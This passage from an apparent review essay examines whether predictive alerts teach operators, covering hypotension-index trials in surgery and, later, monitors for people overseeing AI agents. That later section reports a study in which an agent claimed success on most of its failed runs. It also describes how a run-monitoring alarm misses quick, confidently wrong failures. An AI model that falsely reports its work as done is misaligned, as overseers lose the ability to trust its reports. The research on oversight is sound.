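The Cleveland and Athens trials both planned to give doctors guidance with the alerts, but only the Athens doctors had instructions to act on it immediately. In Cleveland, doctors in Maheshwari and colleagues' trial agreed beforehand to a shared way of interpreting the readings. When an alert came, a researcher in the operating theatre was to work out, where possible, which of six responses fitted the readings, and tell the doctor. The contrast between the two trials therefore may not show that an alert works only when guidance comes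 with it.

There was also more room for improvement in the Athens trial than in the Cleveland one. In Athens, the time-weighted average of hypotension was 0.50 mmHg without the index and 0.16 with it. In Cleveland, it was about 0.14 in both groups. The alert and protocol may have brought the Athens patients roughly to the level that Cleveland patients reached without them. Tsoumpa and colleagues suggest that the Cleveland doctors treated their comparison patients aggressively because researchers had told them to avoid hypotension. But the Athens doctors had the same instruction, so this can't be the whole explanation.

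Frassanito and colleagues' trial comes closer to testing the alert itself, because both groups had a protocol. The index group still did far better. But the other group's protocol called for drugs to raise blood pressure only once it had fallen below 65 mmHg, so those doctors had to wait for the hypotension that the trial was measuring, and any earlier trigger might have helped. The mix of operations also differed, with purely keyhole surgery for 15 of the 30 patients in the index group and six in the other group.

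Bao and colleagues' result suggests that doctors can do well without being told to act on every alert, since the doctors in the study were free to ignore them. But the study had no randomly chosen group without the index. When the researchers compared their patients with others who had surgery at around the same time, and adjusted for differences between them, the estimated reduction in time with low blood pressure shrank from 65 to 35 per cent. The patients or their care may have differed in other ways that the adjustment missed.

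Cleveland and Athens both used an alert threshold of 85, so the threshold can't explain their different results. After their trial, Maheshwari and colleagues suggested that a lower threshold might help by giving doctors more time, and they also suggested a simpler treatment scheme. Aloziem, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility of Hypotension Prediction Index-Guided Monitoring for Epidural Labor Analgesia*, tried both, using a threshold of 75, in patients having epidurals during labour. They found no significant difference in how quickly patients got treatment, but with 30 patients they could hardly have detected one.

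Doctors may need the extra time. In Rellum and colleagues' recordings, the delayed alert came an average of 2.6 minutes before hypotension. The Athens protocol made doctors wait five minutes after giving fluid before deciding whether to give more, so a doctor who started with fluid might not know whether it had been enough until after the pressure was due to fall. Like the tank's slow valve, fluid takes time to have an effect, and a doctor who knows how long each treatment takes to work can make better use of the warning.

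Greater attention to blood pressure is harder to rule out as an explanation. In all these trials the anaesthetists knew which patients had the index, and those in Athens also knew that the researchers wanted to reduce hypotension. An extra monitor with its own alarm keeps doctors thinking about blood pressure even if its predictions are poor. For this reason, Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues rate the hypotension results in their meta-analysis as at high risk of bias. They also warn of possible commercial bias in several trials. The 917-patient trial had no extra researchers watching in theatre, so it was closer to ordinary practice, but it did not record how much hypotension patients had or how closely doctors followed the protocol.

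The most we can say is that a warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and that doctors probably act more often when a protocol requires it. To separate the effect of the alert from that of the protocol, a trial would need four groups: alert only, protocol only, both and neither. The protocol-only group would also need a rule for starting treatment before the pressure reaches 65 mmHg. Otherwise, the trial would repeat the problem in Rome.

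### Is the index better than watching the pressure?

Researchers disagree over whether the index is any better than the obvious rule of acting when the pressure drops to some level above 65.

Maheshwari and colleagues cite an early study in which the index correctly identified 92 per cent of the cases that led to hypotension five minutes later, and 92 per cent of those that did not. Critics think the way its developers selected the data made the index look more accurate than it was. Such a test is too easy if it compares patients who are about to have low blood pressure only with patients whose pressure is comfortably high, because clinicians could also tell them apart with an ordinary pressure gauge.

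The index also follows blood pressure closely. According to the meta-analysis, a score of 85 typically corresponds to a mean pressure of about 72 mmHg, so the alert may work much like an ordinary alarm set at 72. Rellum and colleagues tested this on their recordings, which contained 448 episodes of hypotension.

| Alert | Average warning | Share followed by hypotension | Episodes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
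| Index reaches 85 | 2.4 minutes | 31% | 1.1% |
| Index stays at 85 or more for 40 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 56% | 1.1% |
| Pressure falls below 72 mmHg | 2.2 minutes | 27% | 0.8% |
| Pressure stays below 72 mmHg for 40 seconds | About the same as the index | 50% | 0.5% |
| Pressure falls below 75 mmHg | 3.5 minutes | 20% | 3.0% |

The 40-second wait accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy. It filters out brief dips almost as well for the pressure reading as for the index. The index still has a slightly higher share of true alerts (56 versus 50 per cent).

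These are calculations from old recordings, and nobody treated a patient using the 40-second pressure rule. Rellum and colleagues also had to use sudden rises in pressure to guess when doctors had given treatment. If they missed some treatments, they will have counted some true alerts as false. They point out that patients with the same score had a range of pressures, so the software may be detecting something in the wave besides pressure. They want trials of the pressure rule before anyone considers it equivalent to the software.

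Simple rules don't all do well. Rellum and colleagues also tested one that extends the trend in a straight line:

predicted pressure = 2 × latest reading − earlier reading.

If the pressure was 76 mmHg a minute ago and is 70 now, the rule predicts 64 in another minute and gives a warning. But if the latest reading is 77 because of a brief upward fluctuation, it predicts 78 and gives no warning. The rule missed more than half of the episodes when predicting one minute ahead, and 96 per cent when predicting five minutes ahead. Blood pressure fluctuates too much for a straight line between two readings to predict it well.

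If the 40-second rule proves as good as the index in practice, it would have the advantage of being easier to learn from. An anaesthetist can memorise "below 72 for 40 seconds", check it against the ordinary monitor and keep using it if the software fails. They would also know exactly what had set off an alert. The index's calculation is secret, and Maheshwari and colleagues expected that some doctors might be reluctant to use a system they didn't fully understand.

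The rule would still be an alert-response rule. Someone who learned it would know when to act, but not whether the patient needs fluid or a drug. The readings on the second screen could help with that choice. Because they don't depend on the prediction, hospitals could also show them when an ordinary pressure alarm sounds. The meta-analysis calls for trials comparing the index with pressure alarms at matched thresholds, which would show how much the prediction adds.

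### Raising the alarm without telling anyone

A hospital in Munich came close to testing the effect of an alarm alone when it updated its monitors in July 2016. Meidert, Hornung and colleagues (2022), in *Do higher alarm thresholds for arterial blood pressure lead to less perioperative hypotension?*, compared 4,222 patients from the three months before and after the change. The update raised the alarm threshold from a mean blood pressure of 60 mmHg to 65 for patients with a tube in an artery and 70 for those with an arm cuff. Nobody told the anaesthetists about the change, and no treatment advice came with it.

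The share of readings below 65 mmHg hardly changed, at 6.05 per cent before and 5.99 per cent after. The share of patients with at least one such reading fell from 80 to 74 per cent. Operations were shorter in the second period, but the odds of having at least one low reading were still 16 per cent lower after the researchers adjusted for this and other differences. The improvement seemed to be limited to patients who had very few low readings, while operations with a very high share of low readings became slightly more common.

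Raising the alarm threshold alone therefore did little for the patients who spent the most time with low blood pressure. This fits the view that training, advice or extra attention produced much of the benefit in the trials of the index. However, the comparison isn't a fair test of a pressure-based warning. For patients with a tube in an artery, the new alarm sounded only when pressure reached the limit, so it gave no advance notice. Staff could also change the alarm settings.

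### What the anaesthetists may have learned

These studies measured blood pressure, treatment and complications. Those results would look the same whether the anaesthetists who prevented hypotension had learned to anticipate it or had simply treated the patient whenever the alert sounded. The outcomes listed for the Athens, Rome, American and 917-patient trials do not include any test of what the anaesthetists expected to happen.

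Maheshwari and colleagues came closest to measuring doctors' reasoning. They planned to record how often doctors' treatment agreed with the recommended scheme. But a researcher in the room was to tell the doctor what the scheme recommended before the doctor chose, so agreement could mean that the doctor had reached the same conclusion or that they had merely accepted the recommendation.

The trials could even hide learning, because they randomly assigned patients, not doctors, to the index. If the same anaesthetists treated both groups and learned from the index to spot a coming fall in blood pressure, they would take better care of the patients without it too, and the difference between the groups would shrink. There is little sign of this in Athens, where patients without the index had about as much hypotension as the hospital's patients before the trial. But the doctors may have used the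 index too few times to learn much.

The possibility is more serious in the 917-patient trial, because it included only hospitals whose staff already had training and experience with the index. If those doctors had learned to anticipate hypotension, patients in both groups would have benefited. Kidney injuries did not differ between the groups, which we would expect if doctors had already learned what they could from the index, but also if it had never been much use.

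Researchers could test the doctors' predictions directly and fairly easily, because the monitor can record the index without displaying it. With the index hidden, they could ask anaesthetists at random moments whether the pressure will fall below 65 mmHg within five minutes, and what the cause would be. They could repeat the test after some of the doctors had worked with the index for several months and others with a 40-second pressure alarm. Better predictions with the index hidden would show that doctors had learned to anticipate a fall in pressure themselves, and better answers about the cause would show that they had learned more than when to expect an alert.

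## Does the same hold for people who oversee AI agents?

An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, such as writing a program or filling in a spreadsheet. The person overseeing it sets the task, may approve some of the steps and decides whether to accept the result. An anaesthetist who suspects a false alert can look at the patient's blood pressure, but people who oversee an agent often have nothing so simple to check. As with the tank, an alert could help them step in without teaching them how the agent behaves.

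None of the studies described here tested predictive alerts with human operators. Any view of what such alerts would teach an overseer has to be inferred from studies of the alerts alone and from experiments with people that did not include the alerts.

### What is different about an agent

The valve at the tank ages slowly, and its lag changes suddenly only when somebody replaces it. An agent can change overnight when its developer switches to a new model. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Use to Oversight* that people's mental models of AI writing systems may quickly become outdated for this reason. Suppose an overseer has learned over several months that an agent often confuses American and European dates. After an update fixes this, the overseer may keep checking every date and overlook the new version's mistakes.

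An AI agent's failure can also leave no visible sign, whereas an overflowing tank leaves water on the floor. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that adds up a customer's charges but ignores refunds. The program runs without an error and prints a plausible total, so the overseer could accept dozens like it and count each one as a success.

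The agent's own report may not help either. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a standard set of jobs on an ordinary desktop computer. The agent's average score was 82.9, compared with 72.4 for people. It fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71, but it claimed success at the end of 64 of the failed runs. It had a command for declaring failure and never used it. In one failed run, it wrote "I've been going in circles" while working, but still marked the task as done.

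Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate deception, but overseers could learn almost nothing from the agent's final report about whether a run had succeeded. The agent had succeeded in 81 per cent of the runs where it claimed success, compared with 80 per cent of all runs.

### From a run's history to an alarm

Kumar and colleagues built a monitor that ignores the agent's final report and follows its behavior instead. At each step it updates six signals:

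- how often phrases such as "not working" or "different approach" have appeared in the agent's reasoning over the last ten steps
- how unusual the step is, for instance in its duration, compared with the same kind of action in successful runs
- how far the next screen differs from what a model of successful runs predicts
- how much text the agent produces
- how its visits are spread over different screens
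- how new the current screen is

The monitor puts these signals on a common scale and adds them up, so that a higher score means more risk. It then accumulates the scores:

accumulated risk = previous risk + score for this step − 0.5, or zero if that is negative.

The risk is a stock, like the water in the tank. Each step adds the agent's score and subtracts 0.5. If a struggling agent scores 1.5 at every step, the risk rises by 1 each time and passes the alarm threshold of 16.97 at step 17. If an agent has a few bad steps and then recovers, the risk drains away and no alarm sounds.

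Kumar and colleagues chose the threshold using only successful runs, to be 95 per cent confident that false alarms would stay below a set limit. The table shows the results at three limits.

| Limit on false alarms | Successful runs with an alarm | Failed runs with an alarm | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 steps |

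The median warning of 31 steps, in runs of at most 100, covers only the 42 per cent of failures that the monitor detected. The others came with no warning. A lower threshold reduces the median even though it can't delay any alarm, so the extra failures it catches must show trouble later or end sooner. The warning is also measured to the end of the run, but the damage may happen earlier. If an agent overwrites a file at step 20 and gives up at step 60, an alarm at step 29 would count as 31 steps of warning even though the file was already lost.

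As with the blood pressure index, a much simpler rule does nearly as well. On completed runs, the total amount of text the agent produced separated failures from successes about as well as the full monitor did, with no significant difference. The monitor had more of an advantage during runs. At the 10 per cent limit, in a test on fresh successful runs, it detected 41 per cent of failures, compared with 34 per cent for an alarm that sounded after a set number of steps. An overseer could remember that long runs tend to fail and use that rule without any software.

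### Silence is not safe here

At the 10 per cent limit, the alarm would sound in about 30 of the 71 failed runs and 19 of the 290 successful ones. About 61 per cent of alarms would therefore be true, far better than the 15 per cent in the earlier plant example. But 41 of the 312 runs without an alarm, or 13 per cent, would be failures. At the plant the figure was about 0.1 per cent, so an operator could sensibly look elsewhere between alerts, but an overseer who did the same with this agent would accept 41 faulty results.

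A more reliable agent would lower the share of alarms that are true. If the agent failed in only 5 per cent of runs and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 25 per cent of alarms would be true. Meyer and Bitan described the same effect when skilled operators, rather than an agent, prevent the problems.

The missed failures also differ from the detected ones. The monitor caught 61 per cent of failures in tasks that used several applications, 22 per cent in browser tasks, and none in tasks with documents or the media player. It detects failures when an agent struggles for a long time, but misses runs that end quickly with a confident wrong answer. In one document task, the agent based its plan on wrong assumptions about the required style but carried it out correctly, so nothing in its behavior looked odd.

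Overseers who learned about the agent mainly from its alarms would therefore get a distorted idea of how it fails. They would see it repeating itself and could reasonably conclude that a short, smooth run is a good one. They also wouldn't learn the cause of the trouble from the alarm. When Kumar and colleagues tried to use the signals to separate failures that a better plan would fix from other failures, they did little better than chance.

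Changing the model can also cause more false alarms. When the researchers replaced the planning model with a stronger one and left the monitor unchanged, the false-alarm rate tripled. They recommend resetting the alarm threshold after any such change. Otherwise, an overseer who has learned to act on every alarm will interrupt many more good runs and may blame the agent.

Kumar and colleagues tested what happens after an alarm, but with an AI supervisor. They reran 70 of the failed tasks. The alarm sounded in 38 reruns, and a stronger model then inserted a correction or ordered a new plan. This rescued 23 tasks, the same number as when they reran all 70 with the stronger planner from the start. They did not test interventions at random moments, so we can't tell how much the alarm's timing contributed. We also can't tell how well a person would do, since someone who had been doing something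 else would first have to work out what the agent had done so far.

### Most steps give nothing away

A run that will fail may look ordinary for most of its length, whereas a tank that will overflow in ten minutes is already filling. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, studied failed runs from customer support, appointment booking, conversations about donating to charity, and two test environments for AI agents. Three language models read each failed run to the end and rated every turn from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the failure. Only 5 to 11 per cent of turns had an average rating of 4 or more, and the first of these came, on average, between 59 and 84 per cent of the way through. Human raters found the same pattern in a sample of 50 runs.

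The raters knew how each run had ended, which probably made the telling turns easier for them to recognise than for someone watching live. An overseer who watches closely from the start will mostly see routine steps, and a forecast display would have little to show until late in the run.

Baidya and colleagues' software combines an estimate based on everything so far, which tends to react early but is less accurate, with one that looks for the few telling turns, which reacts later and is more accurate. A further component decides whether to alert now or wait. A setting called α, between 0 and 1, controls how it balances accuracy and delay:

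value of alerting now = α × accuracy − (1 − α) × cost of delay.

Suppose an alert halfway through a run would be right 70 per cent of the time, and one nine tenths of the way through 85 per cent. Let the penalty for delay be the share of the run that has passed. With α at 0.5, the early alert scores 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10 and the late one scores −0.025, so the software should alert early. With α at 0.9, the early alert scores 0.58 and the late one scores 0.675, so the software should wait.

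A company can change α at any time without retraining the software, but the same alert would then mean something different. An overseer who had learned that alerts come late and are usually right would need to learn the new pattern, and might not know that anything had changed.

At its most accurate settings, ignoring delay, the system was right about 78 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the type of run. Baidya and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether alerts were correct and how early they came, but not how well the responses worked. They also didn't study whether anyone learned to recognise the telling turns.

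### What programmers checked, and what they missed

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 participants with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, such as the missing refunds, and passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

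Participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. The study had two rounds of three tasks each, and between rounds participants saw how their first three solutions had actually performed. The table shows their progress on the silent defects in each round.

| Stage reached | Round 1 | Round 2 |
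|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it (by any route) | 28% | 51% |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but much of it could not have revealed the problem. In the refund task, running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code would probably have revealed nothing. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should be zero. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed a defect but didn't see what it meant. Some of Manzey and colleagues' students had made the same mistake with their readings.

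In the second round, people checked about as often as in the first, but they were better at recognising the defects. They may have learned something about the agent. All the silent defects involved a less obvious requirement or an unusual case, and someone who had understood this would know where to look. But everyone saw their results between rounds, so the improvement could also have come from practice. Some participants may have learned more about the experiment than about the agent. One said that failing a task they had thought was right made them suspect a trap.

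A visible failure warns the overseer that the agent can be wrong, although it is not a predictive alert. Participants in the study's earlier interviews said such failures woke them up. In the experiment, however, people fixed 39 per cent of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40 per cent of those that came after it. This comparison is weak because half of the "before" cases were in the second round, when participants had already seen a visible failure in the first.

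The timing seemed to matter more. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time and that a single success can undo the effect.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the drop. If the correct task had merely cancelled the warning, the success rate should have returned to about 39 per cent, but it fell to 9. Only six people had the tasks in that order, and they may have been weaker programmers. The difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty, though the researchers call it suggestive. The explanation also fits poorly with Manzey and colleagues' finding that a failure of the aid affected people more strongly than a run of correct advice.

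Even if the effect is real, it concerns vigilance. An overseer with a better mental model of the agent would still know after one success which kinds of requirement the agent tends to miss. If people stop being careful after one success, they probably learned "be careful now" from the failure, which is close to a rule for responding to alerts.

The experiment also shows how hard it would be to detect with software whether an overseer is paying proper attention. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect, though some of that time presumably went into the repair. They also spent more of that time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. None of the other measures, which were eye movement patterns, heart rate and breathing, reliably distinguished success from failure.

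### Does it help to know how the system works?

Many proposals for better oversight assume that people who understand a system will notice its mistakes. Rismani and colleagues tested this assumption with two kinds of mental model. A functional model covers what a system does and how to use it, while a structural model also covers how it works inside.

The researchers had 48 people who understood little about AI writing assistants use one to write a cover letter. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use it. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how a language model generates suggestions, how the software filters them and how the user's text affects them. The assistant offered up to five suggestions at a time, and the researchers had it insert a spelling or grammar mistake into two of them.

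People who watched the longer video did better on questions about how the assistant worked. But their letters contained more errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation, and they accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. They also seemed to find the assistant easier to use, though that difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent and led people to trust it too much.

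The evidence for lower vigilance is not strong. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, accepted them or edited them. The analysis of faulty suggestions was exploratory, and the share of accepted suggestions that contained mistakes did not differ significantly. In a pilot with eight people, the result went the other way. Of the suggestions that people with the structural explanation accepted, 11 per cent contained mistakes, compared with 22 per cent for the others. The structural group also had fewer native English speakers, 10 of 24 compared with 16 of 24. Rismani and colleagues found no sign that this difference explained which suggestions people accepted, but it could still have affected the number of errors in the letters.

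The longer video explained how the assistant produced suggestions, but the mistakes came from an extra step the researchers had added, which their outline of the video doesn't mention. Someone who learns that the software filters its suggestions might even expect fewer mistakes.

The experiment is evidence against the belief that explaining how a system works is enough to make people oversee it well. It is weaker evidence on whether knowing where the system fails helps. The participants may not have needed special knowledge, since most of them noticed the mistakes and anyone who writes English regularly could correct them. They had 20 minutes to finish a letter and no reward for perfect spelling. Noticing a defect in an agent's code requires much more knowledge, and Python skill did seem to help with that. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per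 cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

### Trying things out on a model

People can also learn about an AI system by changing something and watching the result. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) studies a type of model that makes this easy. Before giving its answer, the model estimates features that people understand, called concepts. A model that identifies birds might first estimate wing colour and beak shape. The user can change any of these estimates with a slider and immediately see whether the answer changes.

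In one experiment, 12 people with expertise in dermatology judged pictures of skin conditions with the help of such a model. In another, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack while a model suggested moves. The model's concepts included the total of the player's cards. Only 23 of the 52 players who had sliders used them, and they made 243 changes in total.

Furby and colleagues counted a single change to nearly 0 or nearly 1 as correcting an error, and everything else as an adjustment, which could mean that the player was unsure or exploring. In the groups with sliders but no heat map of the image, 80 per cent of changes to an accurate model were adjustments, while 64 per cent of changes to a less accurate model were corrections. People apparently used the same slider to explore the accurate model and to correct the less accurate one, although the researchers inferred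 these purposes only from how the slider moved.

Seeing the concepts brought people's decisions closer to the model's, but did not make them significantly more accurate. Being able to change the concepts, rather than only see them, made little difference to accuracy. Furby and colleagues conclude that people had to interact with the model several times to understand how it reached its answers. They also found that using the sliders often increased trust in the model, sometimes when that trust was unwarranted.

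A user can easily test a guess with a slider because they can move it back. Kessel and Wickens thought that people who steer a system learn partly by testing guesses in this way. An overseer who steps into an agent's run, however, never sees what would have happened otherwise. In Kumar and colleagues' runs, 59 of the 71 failures contained phrases that suggested trouble or a change of approach, but so did 131 of the 290 successes. An overseer who took over whenever such a phrase appeared would interrupt 190 runs, 69 per cent of which would have succeeded.

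The overseer could not discover this. As with the valve at the tank, each rescued task would look like proof that the agent had needed help. They would learn more by waiting to see whether the agent recovers, but they could permanently lose a file or a payment.

### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a stronger claim than any drawn from these experiments. They argue that reliable oversight depends on abilities such as critical judgement, that long use of AI systems weakens those abilities, and that "oversight degrades the overseer." They see this decline as Bainbridge's irony applied to agents, and warn that poor oversight could also feed back into the training of later models.

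Mitchell and colleagues explain convincingly why overseeing an agent is hard. The person must pursue their own goal while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them, and it asks for approval so often that people stop looking at what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and others in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants also assumed that code that passed its tests was correct, with poor results.

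But this evidence mostly shows that people oversee agents badly, not that overseeing makes them worse at it. Someone who approves the fiftieth request without reading it may be bored, and could do the job well the next morning. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for a lasting loss of ability largely on research into the use of AI and automation in general, including research on people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with AI differs from checking an agent's work, and a person who checks that work properly gets practice that someone who simply accepts it does not.

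The experiments on removing aids give the claim only partial support. Of the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies, only the Polish one found a clear loss, and the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment got better at diagnosis even while an aid was doing it for them. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who often delegated work to agents fixed about as many silent defects as people who rarely did. If overseeing agents quickly destroyed the ability to judge the agents' work, the frequent users should have done worse. However, the study had 36 participants, who chose how much to use agents, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

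Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who learn a job with an AI agent may never acquire the knowledge they need to oversee it, which is a different problem from losing a skill. A programmer with ten years' experience could approve an agent's code carelessly for a year and probably still find the missing refund when asked to look. A beginner who had spent that year approving code might not know what to test, because they had never learned.

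## How should alerts be designed so that operators keep learning?

Operators who start work with an alert already in place don't get the years of manual control from which their predecessors learned. The design of the alert and the work around it may make up for some of that. The experiments on learning suggest six principles. The table gives the reason for each, a test that could prove it wrong, and its drawback. The evidence for them comes mostly from other kinds of task, and nobody has yet confirmed any of them with predictive alerts.

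| Principle | Why it should help | How to test it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the trend and its cause with the alert | Operators can connect the warning with the process | Turn the alert off and ask for the cause of a new fault | Screen space and attention |
| Ask for the operator's own forecast first | A wrong guess reveals a misunderstanding | Compare later predictions by people who did and did not have to guess | Time, and irritation if alerts are frequent |
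| Match guidance to the time available and the operator's skill | People work out more for themselves when it is safe to do so | Compare matched guidance with a fixed kind, then remove both | Alerts that behave less predictably |
| Withdraw help as skill grows | Operators practise what they can almost do | Compare shrinking help with constant help and with none | More mistakes during training |
| Schedule practice without alerts | Operators keep searching and judging for themselves | Compare unaided skill after several months with and without practice | Staff time or a simulator |
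| Show the outcome of each intervention | Operators learn how long actions take and which alerts were false | Ask operators what share of alerts is true | Somebody has to work out what would have happened otherwise |

### Displays that show the cause

Designers of conventional displays anticipate events and decide what operators will need to see during them. In ecological interface design, which Vicente and Rasmussen developed, designers start from how the plant works, so that operators also have the information they need when something unexpected happens.

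At the tank, such a display could put the inflow, the normal outflow and the rate of rise side by side. Without a leak, they obey a simple rule:

rate of rise = inflow − outflow.

In the earlier example, the automatic controller hides a growing leak by opening the inlet further. After 20 hours, the level gauge still reads 60 cm. But the inlet is now supplying 4 cm a minute, normal use takes 2 and the level isn't rising, so 2 cm a minute must be going somewhere else. An operator who sees all three figures together can spot the leak ten hours before the level begins to fall, and can also see what kind of fault it is.

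*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) tested ecological displays on a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. Six crews took part, all licensed to run the plant that the simulator copies. The new displays covered only the turbine side, so the results come from the six people who ran that side. Each crew worked through six scenarios, and plant procedures covered the faults in only three of them. The crews used a computer version of the plant's original wall panels, an improved version with some added graphs, or the ecological displays. The alarms were the same in all three cases, and an expert scored the operators' actions against solutions prepared in advance.

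The ecological displays had a marked advantage only before the first alarm in scenarios that no procedure covered. Elsewhere the differences were negligible. The displays did not help operators deal with those unfamiliar faults after the alarm, although theory had predicted that they would.

So the displays helped when operators had to notice for themselves that something was going wrong, a task a predictive alert would otherwise do for them. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only six crews and needs repeating. The operators also had the displays in front of them throughout, so the study measured their performance with the displays, not what they had learned from them. Someone who looks at inflow and outflow together every day may learn to reason about where the water goes, or may only learn that two bars should be the same height. To find out, Lau and colleagues would have had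 to put the operators back on the old panels and give them another unfamiliar fault.

Displays like these give continuous feedback, whereas a warning arrives only when a limit is near. The difference also matters when driving with adaptive cruise control, which slows a car to keep its distance from the one ahead but can brake only so hard. A driver who can always see how much of that braking the system is using could learn which situations push it close to its limit, while one who gets only a warning learns that the limit exists and perhaps little about what leads up to it.

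However, operators learn nothing from continuous feedback when they aren't looking at it, and Bainbridge pointed out how soon people stop looking when nothing happens. It therefore makes sense to combine continuous feedback with alerts. An alert can prompt the operator to look at the screen, which can show the last half hour of inflow, outflow and level so that the operator sees how the problem developed.

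### Making time for the operator's own forecast

In Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments, people who made their own choice before seeing the AI's recommendation did not learn from it. Asking for a guess is probably useful only if people then have to compare their guess with what happened.

The tank's slow valve makes this easy to arrange. When the alert sounds at 64 cm, the display prompts the operator to estimate where the level will stop if they close the valve now. The operator enters 66 and closes the valve. Four minutes later, when the operator may be busy with something else and have forgotten the guess, the display shows the saved 66 beside the actual level of 72.

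This takes time, and how much time there is depends on the action as well as the alert:

time to spare = time until the limit − time the action takes to work.

The table applies this to an alert that comes 8 minutes before an overflow.

| Valve lag | Time to spare | What the operator could get |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 4 minutes | A question about where the level will stop, then a free choice of action |
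| 6 minutes | 2 minutes | The forecast curve and a reminder of the lag |
| 7.5 minutes | 30 seconds | An instruction to close the valve |

The cut-offs are illustrative, since no experiment has established where they should be. The scheme also depends on the software having the right lag. If the valve's lag is now 10 minutes and the software still uses 4, it will show the operator a question meant for when there is plenty of time, even though it is already too late to prevent a spill.

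The operator's skill matters as well as the time available. In the chess experiment, strong players needed to know only that a moment was critical, while weaker players benefited less from knowing this. So a beginner at the tank may need the reminder about the lag even with 4 minutes to spare.

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives designers a reason to be cautious about letting a language model decide when to step in and what to reveal. In the study, four models, including GPT-5.2, monitored a language model playing a student as it worked through mathematics, programming and brain-teaser problems. Each monitoring model saw the student's reasoning a few words at a time and could interrupt once. On average, the models interrupted in 90 per cent of cases, after seeing 18 per cent of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98 per cent of the problems that the student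 would have solved alone.

People given the same job on 30 of the brain teasers interrupted in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 94 per cent for the models. They also waited much longer, interrupting after about three quarters of the reasoning, while the models interrupted after about one quarter. People revealed the full solution in 5 per cent of their messages, compared with 14 per cent for the models.

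Newer models may behave differently, but the finding about timing is fairly convincing because people and models watched the same reasoning. Teo and colleagues also report that the interruptions did not help the student with similar problems later, but this evidence is much weaker. The student could learn only by having the earlier problem in its prompt, and earlier problems without an interruption did not reliably help it either, so the experiment is a poor test of whether help interferes with learning.

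When the models were given the student's complete answer and whether it was correct, they interrupted in 54 per cent of cases, and almost never when the student was right. Without that information, they had apparently interrupted because they could not predict whether the student would manage. Plant software has an advantage because it can calculate how long the operator has before help becomes necessary. At 64 cm with a 4-minute valve, the operator has 4 minutes, so the software can wait to see whether the operator manages alone.

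### How much does an alert need to spell out?

A short alert leaves the operator more to work out. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on whether people can manage with shorter alerts. The 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones and clicked on any that reached a critical value. Before each 17-second scene, a briefing listed either most or only a few of the problems to come. A voice assistant then announced problems as they arose, so only the briefing gave advance warning.

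For 56 participants, the assistant named every problem in full, as in "drone 3, battery low", in the order they occurred, until it ran out of speaking time. For the other 58, it shortened alerts about problems that the briefing had given them reason to expect, saying only "battery low", for example. It used the time saved to report problems that the briefing had left out.

People with the second assistant caught 85.8 per cent of problems, compared with 78.5 per cent for the others. Nearly all of the gain came in scenes where the briefing had covered little. The shortened alerts caused few difficulties. People found a correct number after 95.3 per cent of them, compared with 97.9 per cent of full alerts, and found it about half a second sooner, measured from the start of the message.

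The shorter wording may not explain the better result, because the two assistants also announced different problems. The first had used up its speaking time before the latest problems arose and announced none of them, while the second announced 83 per cent.

After each scene, participants marked which values they believed had been critical. The two groups were about equally accurate on average, so people who had filled in the missing half of an alert from their own knowledge had not built a better picture of what had happened. One participant said that each problem "was forgotten as the next came up". Das and colleagues can't tell whether people never formed the fuller picture or formed it and lost it within seconds. They suggest that people may need different support for handing over to someone else, learning or reviewing events than for only acting in time.

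Leaving gaps in an alert therefore makes people think, but they may not learn how the system behaves. Participants who saw "battery low" had to remember a briefing to fill in the rest. Similarly, an alert that read only "overflow likely" would make the tank operator remember which tank was filling, but wouldn't require them to think about the valve's lag. If designers want operators to learn the lag, they should leave it for operators to work out.

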